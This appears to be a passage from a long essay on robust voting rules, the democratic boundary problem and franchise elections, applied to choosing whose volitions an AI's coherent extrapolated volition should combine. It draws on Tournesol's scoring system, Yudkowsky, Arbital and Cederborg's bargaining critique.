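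### More than one dimension

A town choosing a site for its library needs a point on a map. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the members' ideal points. On a line, it is the ordinary median. In two or more dimensions, it settles where the members' pulls cancel out, as if each pulled with the same force at any distance. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving one member's ideal point directly away from the geometric median does not move the median. Its breakdown point is still 50%.

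Gaps matter less when opinions don't lie along a line. Suppose 50 people live in one village and 51 in another, 10 km away, and everybody wants the library in their own village. Two newcomers to the smaller village move the geometric median the full 10 km. Now suppose 100 people live in each of three villages, all 10 km from one another. Two newcomers to one village move the median about 80 metres towards it, and 74 would move it all the way there.

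The geometric median lacks two advantages of the ordinary median. On a line, no other position can beat the median in a majority vote, but with three equal villages, every site loses to some other site that is nearer to two of them. Members can also gain under the geometric median by misreporting their ideal points. Taking the median separately in each dimension is less open to such misreporting, but the result can lie outside the region that the members' points enclose. If three people divide a budget among three projects and each wants all the money for a different one, the separate medians give every project nothing. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) contrasts this with the geometric median, which gives each project a third and always stays within the region that the members' points enclose.

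### A median with a limit per person

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, looked for a rule for rating huge numbers of items, most of which get only a few votes. The median is little help there, because a lone voter determines it completely. Their regularised median is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances |z − xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the position of member i, zero is a default and L is a positive number. The sum of distances by itself would give the ordinary median. The first term adds a penalty for moving away from the default, and a smaller L makes the penalty heavier.

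At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

z/L = number of members above z − number of members below z.

Each member exactly at z can count as any value from −1 to +1. Adding one member can move the result by at most L.

1. Before anyone joins, the slope is zero at the old result. It rises by at least d/L whenever z rises by d, because the penalty contributes d/L and the distances never make it fall.
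2. A new member adds a distance whose slope is between −1 and +1.
3. At the new result, the total slope is zero again, so the old members' part of it must be between −1 and +1.
4. The new result is therefore within L of the old one. Otherwise the old members' part would have changed by more than 1.

Each newcomer can move the result by at most L, so k newcomers can move it by at most k × L, wherever they stand. Suppose L is 0.1, with 50 members at −5 and 51 at 5. Under this rule the result is 0.1, and two newcomers at −5 move it to −0.1. The ordinary median would jump from 5 to −5.

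The limit applies to each person, so it is weak in a large population. With L at 0.1, a lead of 50 people is enough to move the result to 5, even in an electorate of 8 billion split between −5 and 5. A hundred newcomers could then move it from one end to the other.

To keep the result steady when a fixed percentage of newcomers joins, L has to shrink as the population grows. If 80 million newcomers may move the result by at most 0.01, L must be 0.01 divided by 80 million. But then 8 billion core members, a hundred times as many people, can move it by at most 1. If the default is 0 and every core member wants 5, the result can be no higher than 1. In general, a unanimous core can move the result away from the default by at most a hundred times the distance that newcomers equal to 1% of the core can move it.

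Allouah and colleagues also give a rule with the same limit per voter in which the default stops mattering once enough people vote. It moves any position outside a window around a regularised median to the nearest edge of the window, then takes the mean. The window widens as more people vote. If L is 0.1 and all positions are within 5 of the default, the window contains every position once there are 400 voters, and the result is the ordinary mean.

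### Scoring videos on Tournesol

Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely, has used a version of the regularised median since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which had over 10,000 active users and 35,000 scored videos by September 2024. Tournesol sets L at 0.1 and aims for the 20% quantile instead of the median. About four in five raters would match or exceed that score, so divisive videos do worse than widely liked ones.

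The default of zero is useful here because a video that hardly anyone has rated should not get a high score. Two raters can lift a video to at most 0.2, which the site displays as 19.6 out of 100. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20, so a recommendation requires at least three raters. Hoang and colleagues chose L by looking at its effect on real scores. They feared that with L at 0.05 only videos with a very large number of raters could get a noteworthy score, while with L at 0.2 three raters could push a video above 40.

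Tournesol's electorate has a very vague boundary because anyone can open any number of fake accounts. Limiting the influence of each account would not solve this. The site therefore gives full votes to people with certain institutional email addresses, and partial votes to people whom trusted users vouch for. On any one video, users without any trust share at most two votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. If ten fully trusted people rate a video publicly, a thousand untrusted accounts share three votes and can move the combined score by at most 0.3. This limit covers only the step that combines the scores. Earlier steps put different people's scores on a common scale, and Hoang and colleagues do not prove a limit for the whole process.

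### Phantom voters

Suppose n members with single-peaked preferences each report an ideal point. Moulin proved in 1980 that the rules that treat all members alike and never reward misreporting are exactly those that add n + 1 fixed imaginary votes, called phantom voters, and take the median of the whole list. This family includes the ordinary median and some much steadier rules.

The positions of the phantoms determine the rule. If half are at each end of the scale, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If one is at each end and the rest are at the same point, the result is a target rule. If they are evenly spaced, the result is what *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* calls the linear median.

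Suppose the library board chooses on a scale from 0 to 80 hours, and its five members want 20, 25, 30, 50 and 60. The linear median adds six evenly spaced phantom votes, at 0, 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80, and takes the middle of the eleven votes, which is 32. If two people who want 60 hours join, there are seven members and eight phantoms, and the outcome rises to 45.7. The same change raises the ordinary median from 30 to 50.

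The regularised median works in a similar way. It is in effect the ordinary median after adding evenly spaced phantoms, one for every 2L of the scale, extending equally far in both directions from the default. A newcomer shifts the middle by half a place, which is never more than L. The number of these phantoms stays fixed as the electorate grows, so they have little influence in a large one, whereas the linear median adds phantoms as members join.

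The theorem about phantom voters covers one electorate at a time, so it would allow unrelated phantoms for groups of five and seven. *New Characterizations* links them with a curve that assigns a point on the scale to each share of members from 0% to 100%. The outcome is the point where the share of members who want at least that much equals the share on the curve. (If the curve jumps or several members want the same point, the two shares may cross without being equal, and the outcome is the point where they cross.) The paper proves that a rule of this kind ignores names and satisfies reinforcement if and only if it uses the same curve for every size of electorate. If, in addition, every point on the scale is a possible outcome, nobody can lose by joining.

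The steepness of the curve determines how far newcomers can move the outcome. When k people join n, the share who want at least a given amount changes by at most k/(n + k), so the outcome moves by at most that change times the curve's steepest slope. The median's curve jumps from one end of the scale to the other at 50%, so there is no such limit. The linear median's curve is a straight line, so the outcome moves by at most k/(n + k) of the scale's width. Random dictatorship limits shifts in probability to the same share. No curve can set a lower limit if a unanimous group must get what it wants, because the curve then has to climb the whole scale between 0% and 100%.

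On a scale with fixed ends, the mean has the same limit as the linear median, and the two rules give the same result when every member is at one end or the other. *New Characterizations* shows that the linear median is the only rule that never rewards exaggeration and, in that case, places the result in proportion to the share of members at each end.

Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the ends of the scale. If the scale ran from 0 to 168, the number of hours in a week, rather than from 0 to 80, the original five board members would get 50 hours instead of 32. The scale, like a target, has to be settled before anyone argues about membership.

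### Changed ballots and changed electorates

Theorists often call a rule robust when small changes in the ballots have small effects. The median is robust in this sense, but it is not steady when the membership changes. *New Characterizations* proves that under any rule that never rewards misreporting, the outcome moves no further than the ballot that changed. With 50 members at 0 and 51 at 10, for example, a member who shifts from 10 to 9 moves the median only from 10 to 9. The result does not limit the effect of newcomers, because they have no earlier position to shift from. Two newcomers at 0 would move the median to 0.

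Lederer's *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* uses one condition about ballots, robustness, and one about membership, reinforcement. Voters report a range of acceptable options on a line, such as "20 to 30 hours", instead of a single favourite. Robustness requires that if a voter drops the option at one end of their range, the outcome either stays the same or moves from that option to the next one in the range.

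The rules that meet these two conditions and three milder ones are what Lederer calls position-threshold rules. For each option, a voter counts as 1 if their whole range lies at or to the left of it, as 0 if the whole range lies to the right, and as a fixed weight between 0 and 1 if the range extends across it. The rule chooses the leftmost option whose average reaches a set threshold. One such rule replaces each range with its two endpoints and chooses the median of all the endpoints. It is the only position-threshold rule that both always chooses an option that most voters name as their sole choice and always chooses an option acceptable to everybody when one exists.

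Neither condition prevents large jumps in the outcome. Reinforcement applies only when two groups already agree. If every voter reports a single option, the endpoint rule is the same as the ordinary median, so it makes the same jump from 10 to 0.

Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, borrow their conditions from robust statistics. They assume a fixed electorate with an odd number of voters and allow a rule to choose several options at once. The planner knows each voter's favourite but not how voters rank the other options. Peak-robustness requires that no unchosen option could beat a chosen one by majority under any rankings consistent with those favourites. Tail invariance requires that the result stay the same when only the lowest and highest favourites on the scale change. The median is the only efficient rule that satisfies both conditions.

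A weaker version of peak-robustness, combined with some further conditions, allows quantile rules. These choose a whole interval, for example from the third-lowest ideal point to the third-highest. Target rules generally fail even the weaker version because they can ignore the majority. They also fail tail invariance because their outcome can depend on the exact position of the most extreme member.

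The median does best by these standards and the target rule does badly, although the target rule is often much steadier when people join. Tail invariance means that the outcome stays the same when an extreme member becomes more extreme, but it can change when another extreme member joins. The median stays at 10 if one newcomer joins at each end of the scale, but falls to 0 if both join at 0.

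## Can the members decide the boundary themselves?

Every rule so far has needed someone to specify the electorate. A group that can't agree on who belongs could vote on that too. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many argued that suburban commuters should have had a say. An earlier referendum could have settled whether to include the commuters. But the organisers would first have had to decide whether commuters could vote in that one, then who could vote on that question, and so on without end, which political theorists call the boundary problem.

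### The regress and some replies

Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives Stockholm as an everyday example and Northern Ireland as a serious one. Voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in referendums, while people in Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, which an Irish nationalist would regard as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be dedicated democrats, so a commitment to democracy doesn't settle which electorate to use.

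The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes. Democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so the group has to exist first. Robert Dahl likewise thought the answer had to come from outside democratic theory.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that the regress depends on a mistaken requirement, that a decision is democratic only if an earlier democratic decision fixed its electorate. Suppose a monarch guarantees everyone an equal say just before giving up power, and the people then reach a unanimous decision. That decision seems democratic, although nobody voted on the rules. If the requirement held, no decision could be democratic, because every country's rules go back to someone unelected.

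This is a convincing account of what makes a decision democratic. But it doesn't help a group that wants to know whether it would have decided differently under a different monarch with a different list of voters.

Arrhenius instead argues that democracy can be an ideal, for example about the fair distribution of power, as well as a method of making decisions. People can then judge a proposed electorate against that ideal without holding a vote.

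The best-known standard of this kind gives a vote to everybody whose interests the decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. He avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything. Critics of narrower versions object that each decision would need a new electorate, and that somebody would still have to rule on doubtful cases. "Affected" is also as vague as "resident". A commuter who drives into Stockholm every day is clearly affected by a congestion charge, but one who drives in twice a year is a borderline case.

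*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that democracy is itself one answer among others to the question of who should decide, and that no single principle will fit every case.

### Choosing an electorate for its outcome

Suppose the group goes ahead and votes on its membership, starting from whatever electorate it happens to have. Lageschulte and Nishimura call such a vote a franchise election. Let A be the present electorate, A′ a proposed replacement and f the rule that turns an electorate into an outcome. A member of A with ideal point x votes for the change if

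distance from x to f(A′) < distance from x to f(A),

votes against it if the new outcome would be further away, and abstains if the distances are equal. The majority decides. Members care only about the outcome, attach no value to anybody's right to vote, and look one step ahead. An electorate is stable if no other electorate would beat it in such a vote.

When ideal points lie on a line and the rule selects the median, every electorate is stable. This follows from the median voter theorem, since a new electorate can only choose another point on the line.

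Letting the members vote on the boundary settles little, as the library board shows. In the earlier example, its members wanted 20, 25, 30, 50 and 60 hours, and adding two newcomers who wanted 60 raised the median from 30 to 50. If the board votes on whether to admit those two, the members at 20, 25 and 30 defeat the proposal by 3 votes to 2. If the two had belonged to the board from the beginning, the median would already be 50, and a proposal to expel them would fail by 4 votes to 3. Either board would vote to keep its current membership, so the library opens for 30 or 50 hours depending on which board came first. (Calculations are original unless a source is named.)

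Outcomes can therefore still depend on the starting point when a first electorate chooses the next one, and here that choice makes the dependence permanent. An extrapolated volition might make the same kind of choice if it could rewrite its own procedure.

When positions lie on a single line and the group chooses the median, a majority never gains by changing the electorate. Lageschulte and Nishimura suggest that this is why economists who used such a line to explain how countries extended the vote had to bring in other forces. One account added the threat of revolt, which led the elite to share power.

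Other rules don't have the median's stability. If the board averaged its five members' wishes, the outcome would be 37 hours. The members at 20, 25 and 30 all prefer 30 to 37, so they would vote to make the member at 30 the only voter, who would then choose 30. A target rule is also unstable. In the earlier example with ideal points of 2, 5 and 8 and a target of 4, no newcomer can move the outcome, but the members at 5 and 8 would vote to make the member at 5 the only voter. In any group with an odd number of members, a majority would vote to make the median member the only voter whenever the outcome differs from the median, provided that the rule gives a lone voter their ideal point.

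### Twenty-seven voters and three villages

In two or more dimensions, even the median's kind of stability disappears. Lageschulte and Nishimura prove that there is an electorate that is unstable under every rule that respects unanimity, which means choosing the members' ideal point when they all share one. They use an equilateral triangle, which can stand for three villages, A, B and C, each 10 km from the other two.

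Seven voters live in each of the three villages. One more lives halfway between each pair of villages, and another lives halfway between each pair of those halfway points. All 27 want the library as close to home as possible.

1. Any two villages together have 14 of the 27 votes, which is a majority.
2. The three points halfway between villages are the only places within 5 km of two villages. If the rule picks any other site, at least two villages are more than 5 km from it, and both would prefer the point halfway between them.
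3. If the rule picks one of those halfway points, say the one between A and B, the library is 5 km from B and 8.7 km from C. A voter lives halfway between that site and the point midway between B and C. That voter's home is 4.3 km from B and 6.6 km from C, so both villages would prefer it as the site.
4. Whatever site the rule picks, two villages would therefore prefer the home of one of the six scattered voters. If that person became the only voter, the library would go there. So the two villages vote to disenfranchise everybody else, including themselves.

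Under the geometric median, for example, the library stands at the centre of the triangle, 5.8 km from every village. A proposal to let the voter halfway between A and B decide alone passes by 15 votes to 12, because the library would then be 0.8 km closer to both A and B, and that voter would gain even more.

The electorate of one is stable because its only member has exactly the site they want and no reason to share the vote again. By step 3, the 14 people in B and C would prefer a different site, but they no longer have votes. An electorate of one is stable under every rule that respects unanimity, even when it is as clearly unfair as this one.

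A group can avoid this instability by giving up unanimity. If a rule always puts the library in the same place, nobody has a reason to change the electorate. Lageschulte and Nishimura also describe a rule that keeps one particular electorate together by choosing a terrible outcome for any smaller one. They compare it to a crude threat, but allow that something like it might suit a class project, where nobody should drop a member of their group.

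### Who risks exclusion

Instability can end with a majority removing people who have an unusual concern, rather than with a single voter. Suppose a town's members disagree only about how much to spend, so their positions lie on a line, and they choose the median. A second group then joins that is neutral on spending but wants the town to protect a wetland. It pulls the outcome one unit off the spending line, directly above the old median. A member 3 units from the median used to be 3 units from the outcome and is now √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, units away. Everybody on the line is now farther from the outcome, so they all vote to exclude the newcomers. A two-thirds requirement would protect the newcomers only if they were numerous enough to block the vote.

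Lageschulte and Nishimura find that such a group can protect its membership by taking a side. If it favours higher spending, it also moves the outcome towards the people who want to spend more, and enough of them may then benefit from its membership to keep it in. This is uncomfortable for borderline members with unusual interests, such as second-home owners. Scientists who want action on a new problem without joining a political camp face a similar difficulty in public debate, though the model leaves out the possibility that they change people's minds.

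A member can also do better by being excluded. Lageschulte and Nishimura's example uses a rule that picks the centre of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with at least half the members on each side, counting anyone on the line itself. In a group of eight, the presence of one member, E, changes which lines fix the circle and moves its centre away from E's ideal point. This is related to the no-show paradox. E would like to leave, but a proposal to remove E would fail because other members would lose by it. Where voting is voluntary, E could choose not to vote.

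### Two committees that keep replacing each other

Electorates can also replace one another for ever. Lageschulte and Nishimura build an example from two groups of three people. Their ideal points have these coordinates, which can be read as kilometres on a map:

- Group A: (1, 3.46), (1, −3.46) and (−5, 0).
- Group B: (−1, 3.46), (−1, −3.46) and (5, 0).

Each group forms an equilateral triangle. Any rule that ignores names and doesn't favour a compass direction must choose the triangle's centre, which is (−1, 0) for A and (1, 0) for B. The table gives the distance from each member of A to three possible outcomes. The last outcome is (0, 0), which either the average or the geometric median would pick for all six members.

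| Member of A | A decides | B decides | All six decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3.46) | 4 | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| (1, −3.46) | 4 | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| (−5, 0) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Two of A's three members live closer to B's site than to their own, so A votes 2 to 1 to hand the decision to B. Two of B's three members likewise live closer to A's site, so B votes 2 to 1 to hand it back.

The groups can differ in size. If B had two people at each of its points, the electorate would alternate between three and six people, so such cycles don't tend towards wider or narrower membership. With three dimensions of opinion, Lageschulte and Nishimura construct cycles of any length. They also find four electorates of three people each, each of which would vote to switch to any of the other three.

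The cycle between A and B depends largely on members being short-sighted. Two of A's members are 3.46 km from the outcome when B decides and 4 km from it when A does, an average of 3.73 km over a full cycle. If all six decided together, the outcome would always be 3.61 km from these two. Although the better outcome comes first in the cycle, these two would prefer the merger if they gave each later decision at least 36% of the weight of the one before it. The third member averages 5 km either way.

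The merger would also last, because no other site could win more than three of the six votes. The six ideal points form three pairs on exactly opposite sides of (0, 0), and no other site is closer to both members of any pair. Even short-sighted members of A would accept the merger by 2 votes to 1 if it were the only alternative to A. They fail to choose it only when somebody offers them B, which is better still for one round.

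The examples also depend on where voters' opinions fall. Lageschulte and Nishimura placed their voters by hand, and they leave open which populations are unstable and whether a computer could find out efficiently. Their triangle is unusual because it is unstable under every reasonable rule. Instability under one particular rule requires much less. For example, if a majority prefers one member's home to the site the rule has chosen, it can make that member the only voter. In practice, though, few groups would consider doing this.

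Lageschulte and Nishimura acknowledge leaving out people's commitment to one another's right to vote, which probably matters a great deal. Restrictions on voting also tend to use traits such as residence, and there may be no such trait that singles out the people a majority would like to remove. They see a closer match in gerrymandering, where politicians draw electoral districts to suit themselves. Voters in the resulting districts may elect representatives who keep the map, even though a majority voting under another map would have rejected it.

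### Members who look ahead

Foresight removes some of these problems and creates others. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies groups in which today's decision determines who will hold power tomorrow. The model assumes that members look ahead, and it excludes circular preferences like those of A and B.

A hypothetical dining club illustrates their findings. Its five founders could admit eight good cooks. The cooks would then be a majority and could admit thirty of their own friends, who would make no further changes to the membership.

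| Members | Yearly benefit to each founder | Yearly benefit to each cook |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 5 | 0 |
| Founders and cooks | 7 | 6 |
| Founders, cooks and friends | 3 | 8 |

Short-sighted founders admit the cooks to get a payoff of 7 instead of 5. The cooks then admit their friends to get 8 instead of 6, which leaves the founders with 3. Founders who look ahead and care enough about later years refuse the cooks and keep their payoff of 5. Founders and cooks would all be better off in a club of thirteen, but the founders can't count on it staying that size.

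Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful members prefer are themselves unstable. They also conclude that members may resist a change that would make the group as a whole better off, because of the further changes it would bring.

In their theory, the arrangement a group settles into also depends on where it began. A dining club that starts with five members stays at five, while one that starts with thirteen ends up with forty-three, even though the people and their preferences are the same. Founders with foresight avoid making a mistake, but clubs that start differently can still end up with different memberships.

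Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, in *Voting for Voters*, study a society that elects new members over a known number of periods. At the start of each period, any member can admit any candidate with a single vote, and nobody leaves. In the simplest version, each member gains one point per period for every friend in the society and loses slightly more than one for every enemy. Friendship need not be mutual, and everybody knows who likes whom.

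Even though one vote is enough to admit someone, it is not always best for members to admit their friends immediately and never admit an enemy. In one of the examples, a founder has five friends, and the society will last four periods. Each friend likes only one person, and each likes a different person. Those five people all like only Dan, and Dan likes only Eve. The founder dislikes everybody except the five friends.

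| The founder's plan | The founder's total, ignoring fractions |
|---|---|
| Admit the five friends at once | 4 |
| Admit the five friends one period later | 10 |
| Admit the five friends and Eve at once | 11 |

If the founder admits only the friends at once, the friends bring in their own five favourites in the second period. The favourites stay for three periods and admit Dan in the last one. The founder gains 20 points from the friends and loses 16 from everyone else.

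Eve's presence changes this because it affects when the favourites would admit Dan. They like Dan but not Eve, so without her in the society they would put off admitting him until it was too late for him to bring her in. If Eve is already a member, they have no reason to wait. The founder's friends dislike Dan, so they keep him out for longer by not admitting their favourites until the last period. The founder accepts one enemy for four periods to avoid having five enemies in two of those periods.

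The founders' identities and everyone's preferences may not be enough to predict the membership. Barberà and colleagues show that if there are at least two founders, one equilibrium is for all of them to admit every candidate immediately. No founder can do better by voting differently, because the others will admit everyone anyway. In one of their examples, two founders can keep the society small for a while by threatening to admit all the people they both dislike if either founder breaks the agreement. Barberà and colleagues doubt that members would often carry out such a threat, since it would damage the society it was meant to protect. But if the founders believe the threat, they end up with a different electorate under the same rule and with the same candidates.

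## What follows for an extrapolated volition of humanity?

How much it matters who is in the extrapolation base depends on the rule an AI would use to combine their volitions. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes such a rule only in words, and it isn't a majority vote.

### How the volitions would combine

Yudkowsky calls people's extrapolated wishes coherent when many people strongly agree and few strongly object. Coherence also increases when the people who agree have a more settled philosophy, and he thinks it should be easier to break up than to create. A wish counts for less if it is muddled, unpredictable or distant. Someone is muddled about a banana if they would complain about not getting it but wouldn't want it once they had it. A wish is distant if the person as they are today would struggle to understand it.

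By these standards, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the AI added up the strength of everyone's wishes, the 10% would win only if their wishes were, on average, more than six times as strong as those of the 60%.

The AI would also need less agreement to stop something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He wouldn't want an AI to fill our lives with cheesecake as a result, but he would want it to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If their volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

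Yudkowsky was already revising these rules when he published them. He writes that he had confused a pleasant way to run the world with a first procedure for finding out which procedure people want. The rules about coherence suit the former, but in a first procedure they might make the programmers' original design too hard to replace, because people who must compromise on everything can hardly vote to abolish compromise. He now thought that a strong enough win should perhaps be enough to rewrite the procedure entirely.

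Neither this paper nor Arbital's later version gives a formula for coherence, a unit for the strength of a wish, or a figure for how much agreement each kind of action needs. Nobody can therefore calculate how far the outcome would move if the base changed. But simple rules with the same features can show where the trouble would lie. (The calculations below are original unless a source is named.)

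### A high bar has an edge too

Suppose the AI acts only if a fixed share of the base wants it to. The base includes 8 billion core members and may include all, some or none of 80 million borderline members.

| Share needed to act | Core support at which borderline members could change the result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% to 50.5% |
| 80% | 79.8% to 80.8% |
| 95% | 94.95% to 95.95% |

Raising the threshold moves the band but leaves it one percentage point wide in every row. Reversals therefore become rarer only if humanity's support for a proposal is less likely to fall near 80% than near 50%.

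Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to bring people's views closer together, because many disagreements rest on factual errors or poor reasoning. He also expects hatreds to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. If he is right, questions that now divide people evenly would move towards unanimity, and some would stop near 80% agreement.

A high bar also makes errors in the extrapolation matter more. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. If the bar were 80%, the AI couldn't tell whether humanity had reached it, and its range of uncertainty would be four times as wide as the range the borderline members can affect. Neither the uncertainty nor the borderline members would change the result if the bar were 50%.

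Yudkowsky describes influence as a matter of degree. On a question such as how much money to spend, slightly less agreement could therefore mean slightly less influence and only a slightly different outcome. But the AI either replaces its first procedure or keeps it, so any rule for that choice that depends on the members has a sudden change somewhere, as with the bridge and the tunnel.

He would also let the AI try more than one definition of what humanity wants. If people's wishes didn't cohere, it could extrapolate them further, then try the steps in a different order, and give up if that failed too. A few borderline members might determine whether the first attempt succeeded, and so which definition the AI used from then on.

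### What counts as doing nothing?

If the threshold for acting is high and the one for stopping an action is lower, the present state of affairs becomes a default, much like the target in a target rule. The outcome then depends on how someone describes the present.

Ageing, which Yudkowsky says he would like to change, is an example. Suppose 70% of people, once extrapolated, want to end ageing and 30% want to keep it. Suppose also that the AI needs 80% agreement to bring something about but only 40% to prevent something. If ending ageing counts as bringing about a new condition, 70% is too few and ageing continues. If each death from old age counts as an event to prevent, 70% is enough. Redescribing the question therefore reverses the result, while adding borderline members equal to 1% of the core could not change it under either description.

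Yudkowsky's partial criterion is that the AI would need little agreement to steer away from a narrow range of futures and a lot to steer into one. But whether a range is narrow depends on how futures are measured, and he does not say how to measure them. Futures without ageing, for example, might be a narrow range biologically but a very wide one in the lives people could lead.

### Why living humans?

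Arbital defends a base of all living humans against both wider and narrower ones. One of its arguments against adding other mammals is that a mistaken inclusion could be permanent, whereas if people would decide on reflection to give animals a say, their extrapolated volitions can arrange it later. Another is that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, and could outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

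Arbital concedes that the people building the AI could use these two arguments to exclude the rest of humanity. They could say that including everyone else might be a mistake, and that everyone else might want something horrible. So the case rests mainly on a third, political argument. Living people can support the project, obstruct it or fight over it. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

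Animals and distant aliens can't withdraw their support. Nor can the dead, although their wishes would be less alien and some of them contributed to the work. Arbital observes that the physicist Leo Szilard will not rise from the grave to complain. (By common estimates, more than 100 billion people have died, so including them all would leave the living with less than a tenth of the votes.)

But small children and uncontacted tribes can't obstruct the project either, and Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. All of these reasons except simplicity also apply to many animals, and plenty of people would take offence if dogs were left out.

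A critical comment below the Arbital article lists some alternatives to one vote per living person: every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, all humans who have ever lived, future generations, and living people weighted by their present influence. The commenter doubts that any of these, or one vote per living person, stands out enough to end the argument. Equal votes are also an odd choice if the aim is to avoid a fight, because they would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

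### Would the living let the others in?

Yudkowsky would let humanity's extrapolated volition determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. This is safe only if a base of living humans would admit others whenever that was right.

Arbital says that if extrapolated humanity didn't choose to protect mammals, then protecting them wasn't right. On one reading, this is true by definition, because "right" means whatever humanity would choose on reflection. But the same could be said for a base of one person, with "right" meaning whatever that person would choose. If the argument works for every base, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

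If "right" means something more, the claim is a prediction and may be false. Some philosophers want the base to include every being that can feel, with new ones joining as they come into existence. They point out that few people would accept a base of only men, even if they were assured that extrapolated men would take women into account. Those men might do so, but women would be taking a risk that a wider base avoids. The risk to animals from a base of only humans looks greater, given how people treat them on factory farms.

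The starting base could decide the matter. For example, suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 billion other beings who would all want a vote, and any change to the base needs 80% support.

1. Start with humans only. If 70% of them want to admit the others, the proposal fails.
2. Start with everybody. The 30% of humans who want to expel the others are only 15% of the enlarged base, so that proposal fails too.

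Each base keeps its own membership, like the library board that voted to keep whichever members it had. With a bar of 50%, the humans would admit the others, and both starting points would lead to the same base. But if only 40% of humans wanted to admit them, the starting point would matter again. A high bar therefore widens the range of opinion in which the starting base stays unchanged. It also means that exclusion can be as hard to undo as inclusion, which weakens the argument that inclusion is risky because it is hard to undo.

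Yudkowsky accepts that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standards, and he is content with that if they all lead somewhere good. He also calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to build in a protection against this, because the programmers would then be deciding for everybody. The programmers may only decline to switch the AI on, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the result and answers yes or no.

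### One per cent who want to do harm

Arbital suggests that volitions might bargain with one another as in a parliament. The idea originally concerned a single person unsure which moral theory to accept. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This protects minorities, because even a small group has some chance of winning and therefore something to bargain with. Newberry and Ord say that their account is not a full formal specification.

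For humanity, each person would have a delegate in a parliament. The delegates have to bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote, although no draw is ever held. If they fail to agree, it is as though one person, picked at random, becomes dictator. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Thomas Cederborg, 2023) showed what a few cruel people could do in such a parliament.

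1. Suppose 1% of people want to hurt everybody else as much as possible. They aren't bluffing. They might sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torment.
2. For everyone else, let a world in which nothing happens be worth 0, the best future 1 and the worst −100.
3. Without a deal, the other 99% face a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of the worst. That is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to each of them.
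4. They would therefore rather give the 1% all the world's resources in return for being left alone, which is worth 0.
5. The 1% will accept if they prefer having everything for certain to a 1% chance of doing their worst.

Suppose a share p of people want to do harm, and the worst future is h times as bad as the best is good. If the best future has a value of 1, the others' expected value without a deal is (1 − p) − p × h. When h is 100, this falls quickly as p rises.

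| Share who want to do harm | Value to everyone else of having no deal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 1% | −0.01 |
| 2% | −1.02 |

Below zero, the others would agree to something worse than nothing. In Cederborg's example, the majority votes for a terrible "lesser punishment" to escape the maximum one. The lesser punishment can be as bad as the AI likes, provided it can think of something much worse. If h were 8 billion, one cruel person on Earth would be enough.

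As in any random dictatorship, the 1% control only 1% of the probability. But the earlier limit on lost welfare assumed utilities between 0 and 1, and here one percentage point of probability is worth as much as the entire future. If it were unclear whether the 1% belonged to the base, nearly everything else would depend on the answer.

Such people might stop being cruel after extrapolation, since they would know more and have thought for longer. Cederborg's argument assumes that some of them stay cruel, and nobody knows how many would. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was more than enough reason not to start bargaining from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

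Other starting points have their own faults. Cederborg notes that without the random draw, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. If the AI did nothing when bargaining failed, the cruel 1% would have no threat to make, but they could still refuse every deal unless the others made concessions to them. People would also again have to agree on what doing nothing means.

### A say over wishes about oneself

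Cederborg proposes to fix this by counting a wish about any member of the base only if it shows concern for that member's well-being or if that member would approve of counting it. This rule excludes the wish to torment heretics before the bargaining begins, which also removes the threat.

This makes the outcome much less sensitive to whether a cruel minority belongs to the base, because its members would have nothing to threaten others with. It does less for beings outside the base. The rule protects only members, so the boundary would determine who is protected as well as who has a vote.

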